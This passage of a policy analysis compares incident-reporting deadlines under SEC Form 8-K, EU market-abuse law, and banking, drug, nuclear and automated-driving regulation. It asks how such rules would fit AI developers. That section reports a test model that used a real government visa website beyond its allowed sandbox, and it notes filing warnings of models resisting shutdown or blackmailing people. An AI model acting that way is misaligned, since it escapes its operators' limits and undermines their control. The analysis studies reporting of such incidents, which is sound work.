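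Companies followed his advice. Debevoise counted 17 that used Item 1.05 before the statement and nine in the rest of 2024, although the second period was longer. The number using Item 8.01 that year rose from six before the statement to 28 after it. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) found a similar split in a later count, with 26 companies under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05 since April 2024. The statement seems to have changed which item companies used without reducing the number of filings. It made an Item 1.05 filing more informative, but it also gave companies that were unsure whether an incident was material a respectable way to disclose it without deciding.

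The SEC imposed its best-known penalties over cyberattacks under older rules against misleading investors. In October 2024 it announced settlements totaling almost $7 million with Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast. All four had played down intrusions linked to a compromise of SolarWinds software. Unisys, which paid $4 million, had described the risk of an attack as hypothetical when it knew hackers had already got in. None of these cases tested Item 1.05, because the companies made the statements before it took effect. The SEC also sued SolarWinds. A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, including those about the company's first 8-K on the attack, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

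Banks and brokers want the SEC to abolish Item 1.05, and five financial trade associations petitioned for this in May 2025, according to freewritings.law's *SIFMA and other industry groups petition SEC for rescission* (2025). One worry is that attackers can use a public deadline against their victims. In November 2023, before Item 1.05 was in force, the ransomware group AlphV announced that it had complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it had hacked, had failed to report the attack.

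When Atkins asked in January 2026 for ideas on reforming Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook on what company reports contain, the banks repeated their request. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) argues that Item 8.01 and the periodic reports already deal adequately with material incidents. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures* (2026) reports that, as a fallback, the associations asked for stronger protection from lawsuits and a definition of an incident closer to the one in the banks' 36-hour rule.

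The weak point in their case is that Item 8.01 is optional. A company that used it would presumably disclose much the same information as it does now, but one that preferred to wait could often do so until its next quarterly report, or its next half-yearly report if the SEC adopts Form 10-S. Atkins said he wants a disclosure regime "rooted in materiality" when the SEC (2026) proposed in November to simplify reports on executive pay. Item 1.05 already has a materiality test, so that principle alone gives little reason to repeal it. The four-day rule still applied in mid-September 2026, when the Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reviewed the law.

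### Trading before the filing

While a company prepares its 8-K, its executives know something that the market does not. *The 8-K Trading Gap* (2015), by Alma Cohen, Robert Jackson and Joshua Mitts, examines what insiders bought and sold between the event and its publication, using more than 15,000 filings with such a gap. The trades earned about 0.4 percent more on average than market movements would explain. When insiders bought shares on the open market, which they do less often than selling, they were right about the direction of the price more often than chance would explain.

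An average gain of 0.4 percent is modest and does not prove that any particular trade was illegal. Still, the pattern is hard to explain by luck. A longer deadline lets a company write a more accurate notice but also gives insiders more days to trade.

Executives and directors must report their own trades in the company's shares within two business days. If a company signs a major contract on Monday and a director buys shares on Tuesday, the public learns of the purchase by Thursday but may not learn of the contract until Friday.

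A cyberattack can leave a much longer gap, because the four days begin only when the company decides the attack is material. Equifax, the credit bureau, discovered a huge breach on July 29, 2017, and announced it on September 7. In between, Jun Ying, the chief information officer of one of its businesses, worked out what had happened and sold his shares for more than $950,000. He avoided a loss of about $117,000 and later went to prison for four months. Item 1.05 did not exist then, but it would not necessarily have closed the gap.

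The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2020 that would have made companies restrict trading by executives and directors between an event and its filing, but the Senate did not take it up. Such a rule would limit the trading without shortening the four days a company has to file.

### The European alternative to a list

The European Union imposes a general duty to disclose instead of using a closed list of events. Under Article 17 of its Market Abuse Regulation, a company with shares on an EU market must publish inside information that directly concerns it "as soon as possible". Inside information is precise, not yet public, and would probably affect the share price significantly if published. The same rule covers mergers, cyberattacks, and events that nobody had thought of when the regulation was written in 2014. American law has no such general duty. A company that stays silent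 about a material fact commits no fraud unless some rule requires it to speak or the silence makes its other statements misleading.

Because the duty is so broad, companies have to judge everything themselves, including when a developing story becomes precise enough to publish. In the classic dispute, Jürgen Schrempp, the chief executive of the carmaker Daimler, told the head of the supervisory board in May 2005 that he was thinking of leaving. Daimler announced his departure only in late July, after the full board had agreed, and the shares jumped. Markus Geltl, an investor who had sold his shares earlier, sued, and in 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that a step on the way to a decision can itself be inside information. Under Form 8-K, thinking about leaving would not trigger a filing, and the deadline would run from the day Schrempp gave notice of his decision.

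The EU has since moved closer to the American position. Since June 5, 2026, companies in a drawn-out process have had to publish only the final event, once it has occurred. Until then they must keep the intermediate steps confidential, and if the news leaks, they must publish it. Under the amending law, the European Commission is also to list examples of final events. The list is only a guide, so the general duty remains, but companies had evidently found that duty hard to apply without examples.

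A European company may also postpone publishing news on its own judgement, if doing so immediately would harm its legitimate interests, the news does not contradict what it last told the public, and it can keep the news confidential. It explains the delay to its regulator afterwards. Under Item 1.05, only the Attorney General can grant a delay. The American rule covers far fewer events but gives the company less freedom to delay disclosure once it has judged one of them material.

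### AI developers as listed companies

Several frontier developers now have to file Form 8-K. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have done so for years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic followed on November 19. Private developers don't have this duty, and neither do many foreign developers with American listings, such as Alibaba. These foreign companies have reported under lighter rules, which mostly require them to repeat what they publish elsewhere.

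Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement on Form S-1. This resembles an advance notice because the company's own plan triggers it. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft, and it published the full document on October 26. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Other warnings, reported in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, include models that resist shutdown, blackmail people or gain access to other companies' systems.

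Companies rarely tell future shareholders such things, but the disclosures the form requires are still about the shareholders' money. Anthropic writes that if its models develop too fast for its safety measures, this could lead to incidents, regulation or damage to its reputation that "could adversely affect our business". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator thezvi argues that Anthropic plays down the danger even to investors by treating the problem of keeping models under control as a fairly ordinary one.

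Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) notes that Anthropic mentioned recent cybersecurity incidents. Mentioning them helps the company avoid the mistake that Unisys made, but investors can't learn from a list of risks when one of them next occurs. They depend on Form 8-K for that, and the form is poorly suited to AI incidents.

In October 2026, while it was still a private company, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real government website over several months. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real site. None of the applications went through, and the State Department found no compromise of its systems. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) thinks this looks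 much like a control incident, the federal government's new term for significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's limits or oversight.

If Anthropic had already been listed, Item 1.05 would probably not have applied, because the item concerns a company's own systems and information, and here the model acted on somebody else's. Hoefer writes that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. On this definition, the item could exclude even a much more harmful attack by a developer's model on an outside company, unless the attack also endangered the developer's own systems. The developer might have other reasons to disclose the attack, such as a lawsuit, but no item on the list covers the event itself.

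Materiality would be the next obstacle. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi. The highest fine under California's AI law that Merken and Scarcella mention, $1 million per violation, equals about eight minutes of that revenue. An incident that cost $50 million to fix would take 0.3 percent of the quarter's revenue. But materiality doesn't depend only on money, and investors might well care about an incident that threatened a developer's reputation or led to new regulation. Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any AI company could hurt its business.

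The test works less well where outsiders bear the danger. A near miss in which a model almost escaped its controls may take the developer a few days of engineering work to fix. A regulator would want to know at once, but a shareholder might reasonably regard it as a problem that the company had fixed. Merken and Scarcella similarly conclude that a company may have no clear duty to publicly disclose alarming behaviour it finds in testing if there is no data breach, harm to consumers, effect on investors or industry-specific rule.

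The list also leaves out AI events that investors can care about. Soon after its listing, Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January to strengthen its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an article and wrote that no incident had prompted it. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the shares were up 8 percent, though other news may have contributed. Form 8-K has no specific item for a decision to start or postpone a training run. In Europe, the general duty could have applied if the decision was likely to move the share price significantly.

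Item 1.04 of Form 8-K, which Congress ordered in 2010, requires a company that operates a mine to report certain safety orders from federal inspectors, including an order to withdraw miners from imminent danger. The company must file whether or not the order matters to investors, even if the mine is a tiny part of its business. Congress could add control incidents to the form in the same way. But a mining company has an inspector who decides that the danger exists and dates the order. Unless somebody did the same for AI, the developer would have to recognise its own control incident before any filing period could begin.

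## Deadlines set by severity in banking, medicine, nuclear power and automated driving

A company has four business days to report almost any event listed in Form 8-K. Other regulators vary the deadline with the event, so a nuclear plant may have one hour to report one problem and 60 days to report another. These deadlines are hard to compare without knowing when each reporting period begins.

### What starts the clock

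A firm has to detect an event, decide whether the law covers it, and notify the regulator. Each step takes time, and how much of that time counts against the deadline depends on when the reporting period starts.

Nuclear plants have the strictest rule. According to Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021), operators must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, within one, four or eight hours of when a nonemergency event occurs, so slow detection uses up the time allowed. This is reasonable when control room operators watch the instruments day and night, since they would hardly miss an emergency shutdown. A design flaw might go unnoticed for years, however, and the 60 days for a written report run from discovery.

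A drug company's reporting period starts when it first receives information about a patient's reaction, and an automated-vehicle maker's starts when it has notice of a crash. The road-safety regulator's order defines notice to include unverified claims in news stories, customer complaints and lawsuits. A company can investigate a claim it doubts, but doing so does not pause the deadline.

Under CIRCIA, a federal cyber-incident law that has not yet taken effect, the reporting period would begin when a firm "reasonably believes" that a serious incident has occurred. A firm may do some checking first, but the agency in charge said in its 2024 proposal that this should take hours rather than days.

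Banks have more freedom because their 36-hour deadline starts with the firm's own determination. The same is true of the four-day deadline under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K and the 72-hour deadline that New York sets for financial firms. In the European Union, the main deadline for financial firms runs from when the firm classifies an incident as "major", but a second deadline runs from when it becomes aware of the incident.

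Suppose staff at a financial firm see suspicious network traffic at 9 a.m. on Monday, confirm a break-in at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and conclude at 9 a.m. on Wednesday that it is seriously disrupting the business. Under the federal bank rule, the notice is due by 9 p.m. on Thursday. Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide for insurance agents, explains that the New York clock can start when technical staff confirm a hack of the firm's systems. On that reading, the New York notice is due by 9 a.m. on Friday, only 12 hours after the federal one, even though New York allows twice as many hours. A firm might argue that the New York clock started on Wednesday, because the state rule's definition of an incident includes its likely effects. The deadline would then move to Saturday.

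A firm knows when it makes a ransom payment, so New York and CIRCIA can both require a report within 24 hours of the payment.

### Cyberattacks on banks and other firms

The FDIC's *Computer-Security Incident Notification* (2021) explains that before the bank rule, banks had no general federal duty to tell their regulators promptly about a computer failure. A bank's suppliers must warn it "as soon as possible" of disruptions of four hours or more, apart from scheduled maintenance. The rule sets no fixed deadline for this warning, so a slow supplier can delay the bank's notice to its regulator without either company missing a deadline.

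The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) has several reporting stages, while the bank rule has one. A firm must notify the department within 72 hours if an incident requires it to notify another government body, is reasonably likely to cause material harm to an important part of its operations, or involves ransomware in an important part of its systems. It must then keep the department informed. A firm that pays a ransom has 24 hours to disclose the payment and 30 days to explain in writing why it was necessary and what alternatives it considered.

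By April 15 each year, the highest-ranking executive and the head of information security must also certify that the firm materially complied with the cybersecurity rules in the previous year, or admit that it did not. This filing covers weaknesses in the firm's defences, which can exist for years without an incident that would trigger the 72-hour notice.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires the most elaborate sequence of reports. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets out the details.

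1. The firm sends an initial notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.
2. It sends an intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed, and an update once normal business resumes.
3. It sends a final report, with the root cause and the costs, within a month of the latest intermediate report.

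The 24-hour limit does not cover incidents that a firm classifies as major after the first day. For those, the firm has four hours from the classification to report. The firm in the example above would have until 1 p.m. on Wednesday, 52 hours after its staff first saw something wrong. A supervisor could still ask why the classification took two days, and could judge the answer more easily than a finding of materiality, because a companion regulation sets numerical thresholds for a major incident, such as more than two hours of downtime in a critical service or costs above €100,000.

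The companion regulation also covers small incidents that add up. Most firms must check every month for incidents that share an apparent root cause. If at least two occurred within six months and together would have met the thresholds, the firm must report them as one major incident. The monthly check is a calendar-based duty, but it can lead to an event-triggered report. A similar check could catch the gradual changes to AI models that concern Delaney and colleagues. DORA also lets firms voluntarily report a significant threat before it causes an incident.

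The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would extend fast reporting beyond finance to sectors including energy, health care, transport and information technology. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). That is more than 50 times the number of companies that file quarterly reports with the SEC. Each covered organisation would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, even if the attack was too small to report. It would send supplementary reports as it learned more. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) notes an exception for firms that report to another federal agency that has an information-sharing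 agreement with CISA.

None of this is in force yet. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed several dates for finishing it, most recently September 2026. It sent the final version to the White House for review on October 1, and the review was still under way on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House Review* (2026). Companies had complained about the proposal's scope, cost and overlap with other duties, and the final text may differ from it. National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

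In the meantime, CISA has improved its voluntary form. Since November 9 it has used the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, to ask about an attacker's methods. Common terms help CISA recognise when two unrelated companies may have suffered the same attack. Because 316,000 organisations could send reports, this could matter more than whether each report arrives within 72 or 96 hours.

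### Drug reactions that are serious and unexpected

Drug companies continually receive reports of patients who became ill after taking their products. Most describe minor or familiar problems, and many have nothing to do with the drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts the reports by whether the reaction is serious and whether it is unexpected. A reaction is serious if, for example, it causes death, threatens life, puts the patient in hospital or causes lasting disability. It is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. The FDA gives the example of liver tissue death in a patient whose drug label warns only of hepatitis or raised liver enzymes.

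If a reaction is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. The company must also investigate, and it has another 15 days to report any significant new information it obtains. All other domestic reactions, including deaths from a danger already on the label, go into a periodic report, which is quarterly for the first three years after approval and annual after that.

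A quarterly report is due 30 days after the quarter ends, so by the formula used earlier for Form 10-Q, the average delay in reporting a reaction is 76 days. The annual report is due 60 days after the year ends, which raises the average to about 243 days. A company may therefore report a death from a well-known side effect to the FDA eight months after it happens.

The rule makes sense, though it seems harsh, because the FDA usually can't help the patient in the report. It can change the label, warn doctors or withdraw the drug, but a case that fits the existing warning rarely gives it a reason to do so. Nobody has to rewrite the rule as knowledge improves, because once the company adds a reaction to the label, later cases of the same severity go in the periodic report instead of the 15-day one.

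A known reaction to a drug can become more common, perhaps because doctors have begun prescribing the drug to frailer patients. The FDA used to require a 15-day report when a company found such an increase, but it dropped the requirement in 1997 because these reports had not helped it find problems promptly. An increase is visible only across many cases, so it belongs in the periodic report, where the company must analyse the whole period.

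The FDA gives a company running a clinical trial seven days to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction if there is reason to suspect the drug, and 15 days to report other serious, unexpected reactions. A quick report can protect the other people in the trial, because the company or the FDA can stop their treatment with the drug.

Companies do not always meet the 15-day limit. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined about 1.6 million reports subject to the limit from January 2004 to June 2014 and found that 160,383, or 9.9 percent, arrived late. Patients had died in 40,464 of the late cases, and reports of deaths were more likely to be late than other reports.

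Ma and her colleagues acknowledge that companies may have spent longer checking reports of deaths, but the rule gives no extra time for this. Their figure probably understates the problem, because it relies on the date each company said it first received the information and leaves out reactions that companies never reported. Even so, nine in ten reports arrived on time, a respectable result for a duty that companies had to carry out more than 150,000 times a year.

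### Telephone calls from nuclear plants

The NRC created its present system of immediate notices in February 1980, less than a year after the accident at Three Mile Island. At first, operators had one hour to report any of 12 types of significant event. The agency has since divided the list by urgency, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* explains. If the plant declares an emergency, it must call the NRC within one hour of the declaration, after it has notified state and local authorities. Other events have three limits:

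- **One hour:** operators depart from the plant's technical rules in order to protect the public.
- **Four hours:** the technical rules force a shutdown, the reactor's protection system operates, emergency cooling water enters the reactor, or the plant tells the press or another government agency about an event.
- **Eight hours:** operators find a seriously degraded or unanalysed condition, a safety system starts up, something could have prevented a safety function from working, an ambulance takes a contaminated person to hospital, or the plant loses an important part of its emergency communications.

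Almost none of these events has to involve harm. The phrase "could have prevented" a safety function describes a near miss in legal terms, and it shows that lawmakers can make near misses a binding trigger for reporting. The wording works partly because each plant has a fixed list of safety functions and engineers know which equipment each function needs.

The duty to report news releases exists because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants to be ready when the public asks about an event. Its *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut many reports of little safety significance but kept those the agency might need "to respond to heightened public concern".

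After the first call, the operator must report at once if the plant gets worse, and must keep a telephone line open if the NRC asks. For most significant events, it must also submit a written report within 60 days of discovery (30 days until 2000) on what happened, the causes, the safety consequences and the measures it will take to prevent a repeat. Plants also file annual reports on the radioactive material they release in normal operation, and send the NRC quarterly performance figures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns.

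In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the nuclear industry's trade association, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to abolish all immediate notifications for nonemergency events. It argued that the industry learns mainly from the later written reports, according to the summary of its petition in the NRC's *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021). NRC staff agreed in part and proposed to drop six of the notifications, including those for emergency cooling, news releases, lost communications and events that could have prevented a safety function. The near misses would still appear in the 60-day reports, so the NRC would get the same information later.

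The staff also considered keeping the notices but extending their deadlines. Operators sometimes report an event within the limit and retract the report after further analysis, and extra time would prevent some of these retractions. But the staff expected this to save little, because operators would still have to write the notices and the NRC would still have to read them.

Even abolishing the six notices would save little. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put the net benefit at $8.1 million over the remaining life of the existing plants, or less than $6,000 per reactor per year. More of the operating savings would go to the NRC than to the plants. A better argument for the change is that officials who read fewer trivial notices can give more attention to the serious ones. The main risk is that officials will have to collect the same information in other ways. In slides, the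 staff warn against shifting the reporting burden onto the inspectors who work at each plant. Connecticut law may also require the notices, in which case the plant there would have to keep making them.

NRC staff asked the Commission in June 2024 to publish the proposal and expected a final rule to take effect in 2026. In April 2026 the NRC was still renewing its event-report forms without changes, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* (2026). In September it proposed a much broader overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight in response to a presidential order. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the overhaul would apply to existing plants and is meant to remove outdated requirements.

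### Crashes of automated vehicles

In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered named companies to report automated-driving crashes, which was faster than writing a regulation. The order covers self-driving cars and cars with "Level 2" assistance, which can steer and control their speed while a human driver remains responsible. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without this margin, a company could avoid reporting a crash because the system had switched off a moment earlier.

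The original order required a first report within one day of notice of a serious crash, and an updated one within ten days. Companies had to report less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly, by the 15th of the following month. By the usual formula, the average delay was about a month. A company with nothing to report had to file a nil return.

NHTSA amended the order in April 2025, effective June 16. Companies now file a single report within five days, instead of the earlier one-day and ten-day reports, if a crash involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. Minor crashes of self-driving cars still go into the monthly report, but only if they cause more than $1,000 of property damage. For Level 2 cars, companies no longer have to report a crash merely because a vehicle needed towing.

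The longer deadline probably doesn't hinder NHTSA much. The agency uses the reports to look for defects and decide whether to investigate, which takes weeks or months, and a company can establish the basic facts of most crashes within five days. The four extra days could matter if a defect might cause another crash in the meantime, but NHTSA can still demand information about a particular crash sooner.

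The reports are less useful for comparing companies. A self-driving taxi firm monitors its vehicles constantly and knows about nearly every collision, even minor ones, while a carmaker may learn of a Level 2 crash only when a customer complains. The reporting deadline starts only when a company learns of a crash, so a company with better monitoring will tend to report more crashes. The order also does not require companies to report total miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate.

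A follow-up report can still leave out important facts. In October 2023 a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's early reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although the company knew about it. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

### Facts first, analysis later

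The table compares the first deadline in each system with what follows it. The entry for CIRCIA describes the proposed rule.

| Regime | Trigger | Clock starts | First deadline | Follow-up | Periodic counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | Computer failure that materially disrupts the bank, or is likely to | Bank's determination | 36 hours | None under the rule | Quarterly Call Report, on finances only |
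| New York financial firms | Cyber incident that is likely to cause material harm, involves ransomware or requires notice to another authority | Firm's determination | 72 hours | Continuing updates; reasons for a ransom payment within 30 days | Annual compliance filing by April 15 |
| EU financial firms (DORA) | Major technology incident | Classification, with a second clock from awareness | 4 hours from classification; normally at most 24 from awareness | Intermediate report within 72 hours, final report a month later | Annual data on technology suppliers |
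| US critical infrastructure (CIRCIA, pending) | Substantial cyber incident, or ransom payment | Reasonable belief, or payment | 72 hours, or 24 for a payment | Supplementary reports | None for firms |
| Marketed drugs (FDA) | Serious and unexpected reaction | Company's receipt of the information | 15 days | New information within 15 days | Quarterly for three years, then annual |
| Nuclear plants (NRC) | Listed events | Occurrence, or declaration of an emergency | 1, 4 or 8 hours | Written report within 60 days of discovery | Annual report on radioactive releases |
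| Automated driving (NHTSA) | Crash with a death, hospital trip, airbag or vulnerable road user | Company's notice of the crash | 5 days | Updates with new information | Monthly report on lesser crashes |

The deadline for a first report depends more on how soon the regulator could act on it than on how much harm was done. A company has 15 days to report that a patient has died from an unexpected drug reaction, but a nuclear plant has four hours to report an automatic shutdown that hurt nobody. The NRC may need to send experts or advise state officials while the event is still unfolding, whereas the FDA usually has to compare a death with other cases before it can act. Within each system, severity helps to decide which events need a quick report.

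This also explains why the first notice can be short. Regulators ask for facts that the firm already has and that let them decide whether to respond. The FDA requires only four facts for a drug report: an identifiable patient, someone who reported the reaction, a suspected drug and the reaction itself. The company does not have to prove that the drug caused the reaction, and under the regulations, a report is not an admission that it did. If the FDA required proof of cause, few reports would arrive within 15 days, and companies would have an excuse to withhold doubtful ones.

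Firms report causes later, once they have had time to find them. The NRC's 60-day report and DORA's final report must both state a cause, and they come after the period when staff are busy with the emergency. The California and New York AI laws require notice of critical safety incidents within hours or days, which will often be too soon for a developer to explain why its model failed.

Splitting a report into stages makes more work for both sides, because the firm has to write more than once and the regulator has to match each report with the earlier ones. NHTSA evidently decided that the facts of a crash change too little between the first day and the tenth to justify two reports. DORA, by contrast, requires an intermediate report even when a firm has nothing new to add. That may be worthwhile when a bank's payment system has failed, since a supervisor who hears nothing for three days cannot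 tell whether the bank is still working on the problem or has fixed it without reporting the fix.

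## Why firms report too little, too late or too much

When a firm files no event-triggered report, the regulator has to decide what the silence means. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied a similar problem by asking when a seller will volunteer bad news about itself.

### When silence gives a firm away

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that under some conditions firms will disclose information without being forced to. Suppose there are ten firms, one at each safety score from 1 to 10. Each firm may publish its score or keep quiet, but it can't lie.

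If all ten firms keep quiet, outsiders assume each has the average score, 5.5, so the five firms with scores of 6 or more gain by publishing. The other five average 3, so the firms with 4 and 5 publish too. The last three average 2, so the firm with 3 publishes, and then the firm with 2 does the same to avoid an assumed score of 1.5. Only the worst firm keeps quiet, and outsiders can infer that its score is 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

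Unravelling depends on outsiders knowing that the firm has something to disclose. If they don't know, a firm with bad news can pass for a firm with no news. Ronald Dye examined this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), as did Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon in *Disclosure When the Market Is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988).

Suppose companies are worth anything from $0 to $100 million, with every value equally likely, and three-quarters of managers know their own company's value. Those managers publish it only if it is higher than the price investors will pay for a silent company, which in this example is $33.3 million. Out of 100 companies, 25 are silent because their managers don't know the value, and these are worth $50 million on average. Another 25 are silent because their managers know they are worth less than $33.3 million, and these average $16.7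 million. The average for all 50 is $33.3 million, so investors are paying a fair price, although half of the silent companies are hiding bad news.

If 96 percent of managers knew their company's value, the price of a silent company would fall to $16.7 million, and only one informed manager in six would stay silent, down from one in three. A regulator that makes firms monitor themselves therefore also makes it harder for them to withhold what they know by appearing uninformed.

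The same reasoning applies to incident reports. Suppose 20 out of 100 firms have an incident and 60 percent of those report it. The regulator receives 12 reports and hears nothing from 88 firms, of which eight had an incident. A silent firm therefore has a chance of 8 in 88, or about 9 percent, of having had one. With q as the share of firms that have an incident and r as the share of those that report it:

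chance of an incident, given silence = q(1 − r) / (1 − qr)

A firm's silence still lowers the chance that it had an incident, which was 20 percent before the deadline passed. If 90 percent of affected firms reported, silence would lower that chance to 2.4 percent. But a regulator usually doesn't know r, the share of affected firms that report, because its records don't include the incidents it never hears about.

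### What a nil return adds

In the unravelling argument, good firms disclose information to distinguish themselves from bad ones. Under an event-triggered duty, a firm with no incident can't do this because it has nothing to file. A nil return lets it state that it had no incident, and forces a firm with a hidden incident to either report it or lie.

Suppose four of the eight firms that failed to report knew about their incident and four had not noticed it. A rule now requires every firm to file either an incident report or a nil return, with a penalty for a false one. If three of the four firms that knew decide to report, the regulator receives 15 incident reports and 85 nil returns, five of them wrong. The chance that a firm with a nil return had an incident is then 5.9 percent, down from 9 percent. If all four report, it falls to 4.8 percent. It can't fall further without better detection,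 because the remaining four firms believe their nil returns are true.

A firm that has already broken the law by staying silent may still hesitate to sign a false nil return. Silence is easy to excuse, because the firm can claim that the event fell just below the trigger or that nobody told the legal department. A signed return makes a named person responsible for a specific statement. The penalty for a false return also has to be large enough to deter lying. If reporting an incident would cost a firm $2 million in lost business and the regulator has a 10 percent chance of discovering a lie, a firm that cares only about money will lie unless the penalty exceeds $20 million.

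The wording of the return also affects what firms report, because a firm that only has to state "We know of no incident" benefits from knowing little. If the return also describes how the firm looked for incidents, the regulator can judge how much weight to give the answer.

### Deadlines that reward not looking

When the reporting period starts at discovery, only a firm that finds an incident faces a deadline and perhaps an investigation. Suppose two firms each have ten incidents. The first monitors its systems well, finds eight and reports seven of them on time. The second finds two and reports both on time. In the regulator's records, the first firm would appear to have had more incidents and to be less punctual, although it was much more careful. The figures on late drug reports also leave out anything that firms failed to discover.

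One remedy is a duty to monitor. American banks must run programmes designed to detect suspicious transactions, so a supervisor can act against a bank that doesn't monitor properly. A bank may also have to report even if it hasn't itself concluded that there was wrongdoing. FinCEN (2025), the Treasury's financial crime bureau, explains in joint guidance with the bank supervisors that a bank must report if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" certain kinds of wrongdoing. It generally has 30 days from when it first detects facts that may justify a report, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

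A regulator can also set the deadline to run from when the firm should have known. Under the federal rule on breaches of health data, an organisation "discovers" a breach on the first day it knows about it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The organisation then has at most 60 days to tell the patients.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission gives companies 24 hours to report information that reasonably suggests a dangerous defect. A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the agency assumes the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found, so the company gains nothing by investigating slowly.

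Under a "should have known" rule, officials usually decide when the reporting clock started after something has gone wrong, when the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time. A cautious firm may therefore protect itself by reporting every ambiguous sign, as some companies did when they filed precautionary notices under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K.

### Crying wolf

Banks are especially likely to report out of caution. They file two main reports on possible money laundering. A currency transaction report is due whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, so it requires no judgement. Criminals can avoid it by making smaller deposits. Banks file the other, a suspicious activity report (SAR), when they find a transaction suspicious, generally if it involves $5,000 or more.

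Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built a mathematical model of the second kind of report. The bank receives an imperfect signal about each transaction. The government sees whether the bank filed a report and decides how hard to investigate. If the government later proves laundering in an unreported transaction, it fines the bank. It never fines the bank for reporting an innocent customer, even a prominent one. Takáts mentions that a bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate.

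Suppose 100 of every 1,000 transactions are money laundering, and the bank's signal is right 90 percent of the time. The signal raises an alert for 90 of the 100 laundering transactions and 90 of the 900 legal ones. If the bank reports only the alerts, half of its 180 reports are correct. Of the 820 transactions it doesn't report, ten are laundering, or one in 82.

In the model, the government investigates harder when laundering is more likely. Suppose it uncovers 41 percent of the laundering in reported transactions and 1 percent in the rest. The bank then has a one in 8,200 chance of a fine for not reporting a transaction that raised no alert. If a report costs $60 in staff time, the bank saves money by reporting even these transactions once the fine exceeds $492,000.

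A fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $10 per transaction, it is worth the expense only if the bank expects a fine of at least $23,000. The table shows what happens at three levels.

| Fine for a missed report | What the bank does | Chance that a reported transaction is laundering | Laundering transactions that the government proves, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Doesn't monitor or report | No reports | 8 |
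| $100,000 | Reports only the alerts | 50 percent | 37 |
| $1 million | Monitors and reports everything | 10 percent | 8 |

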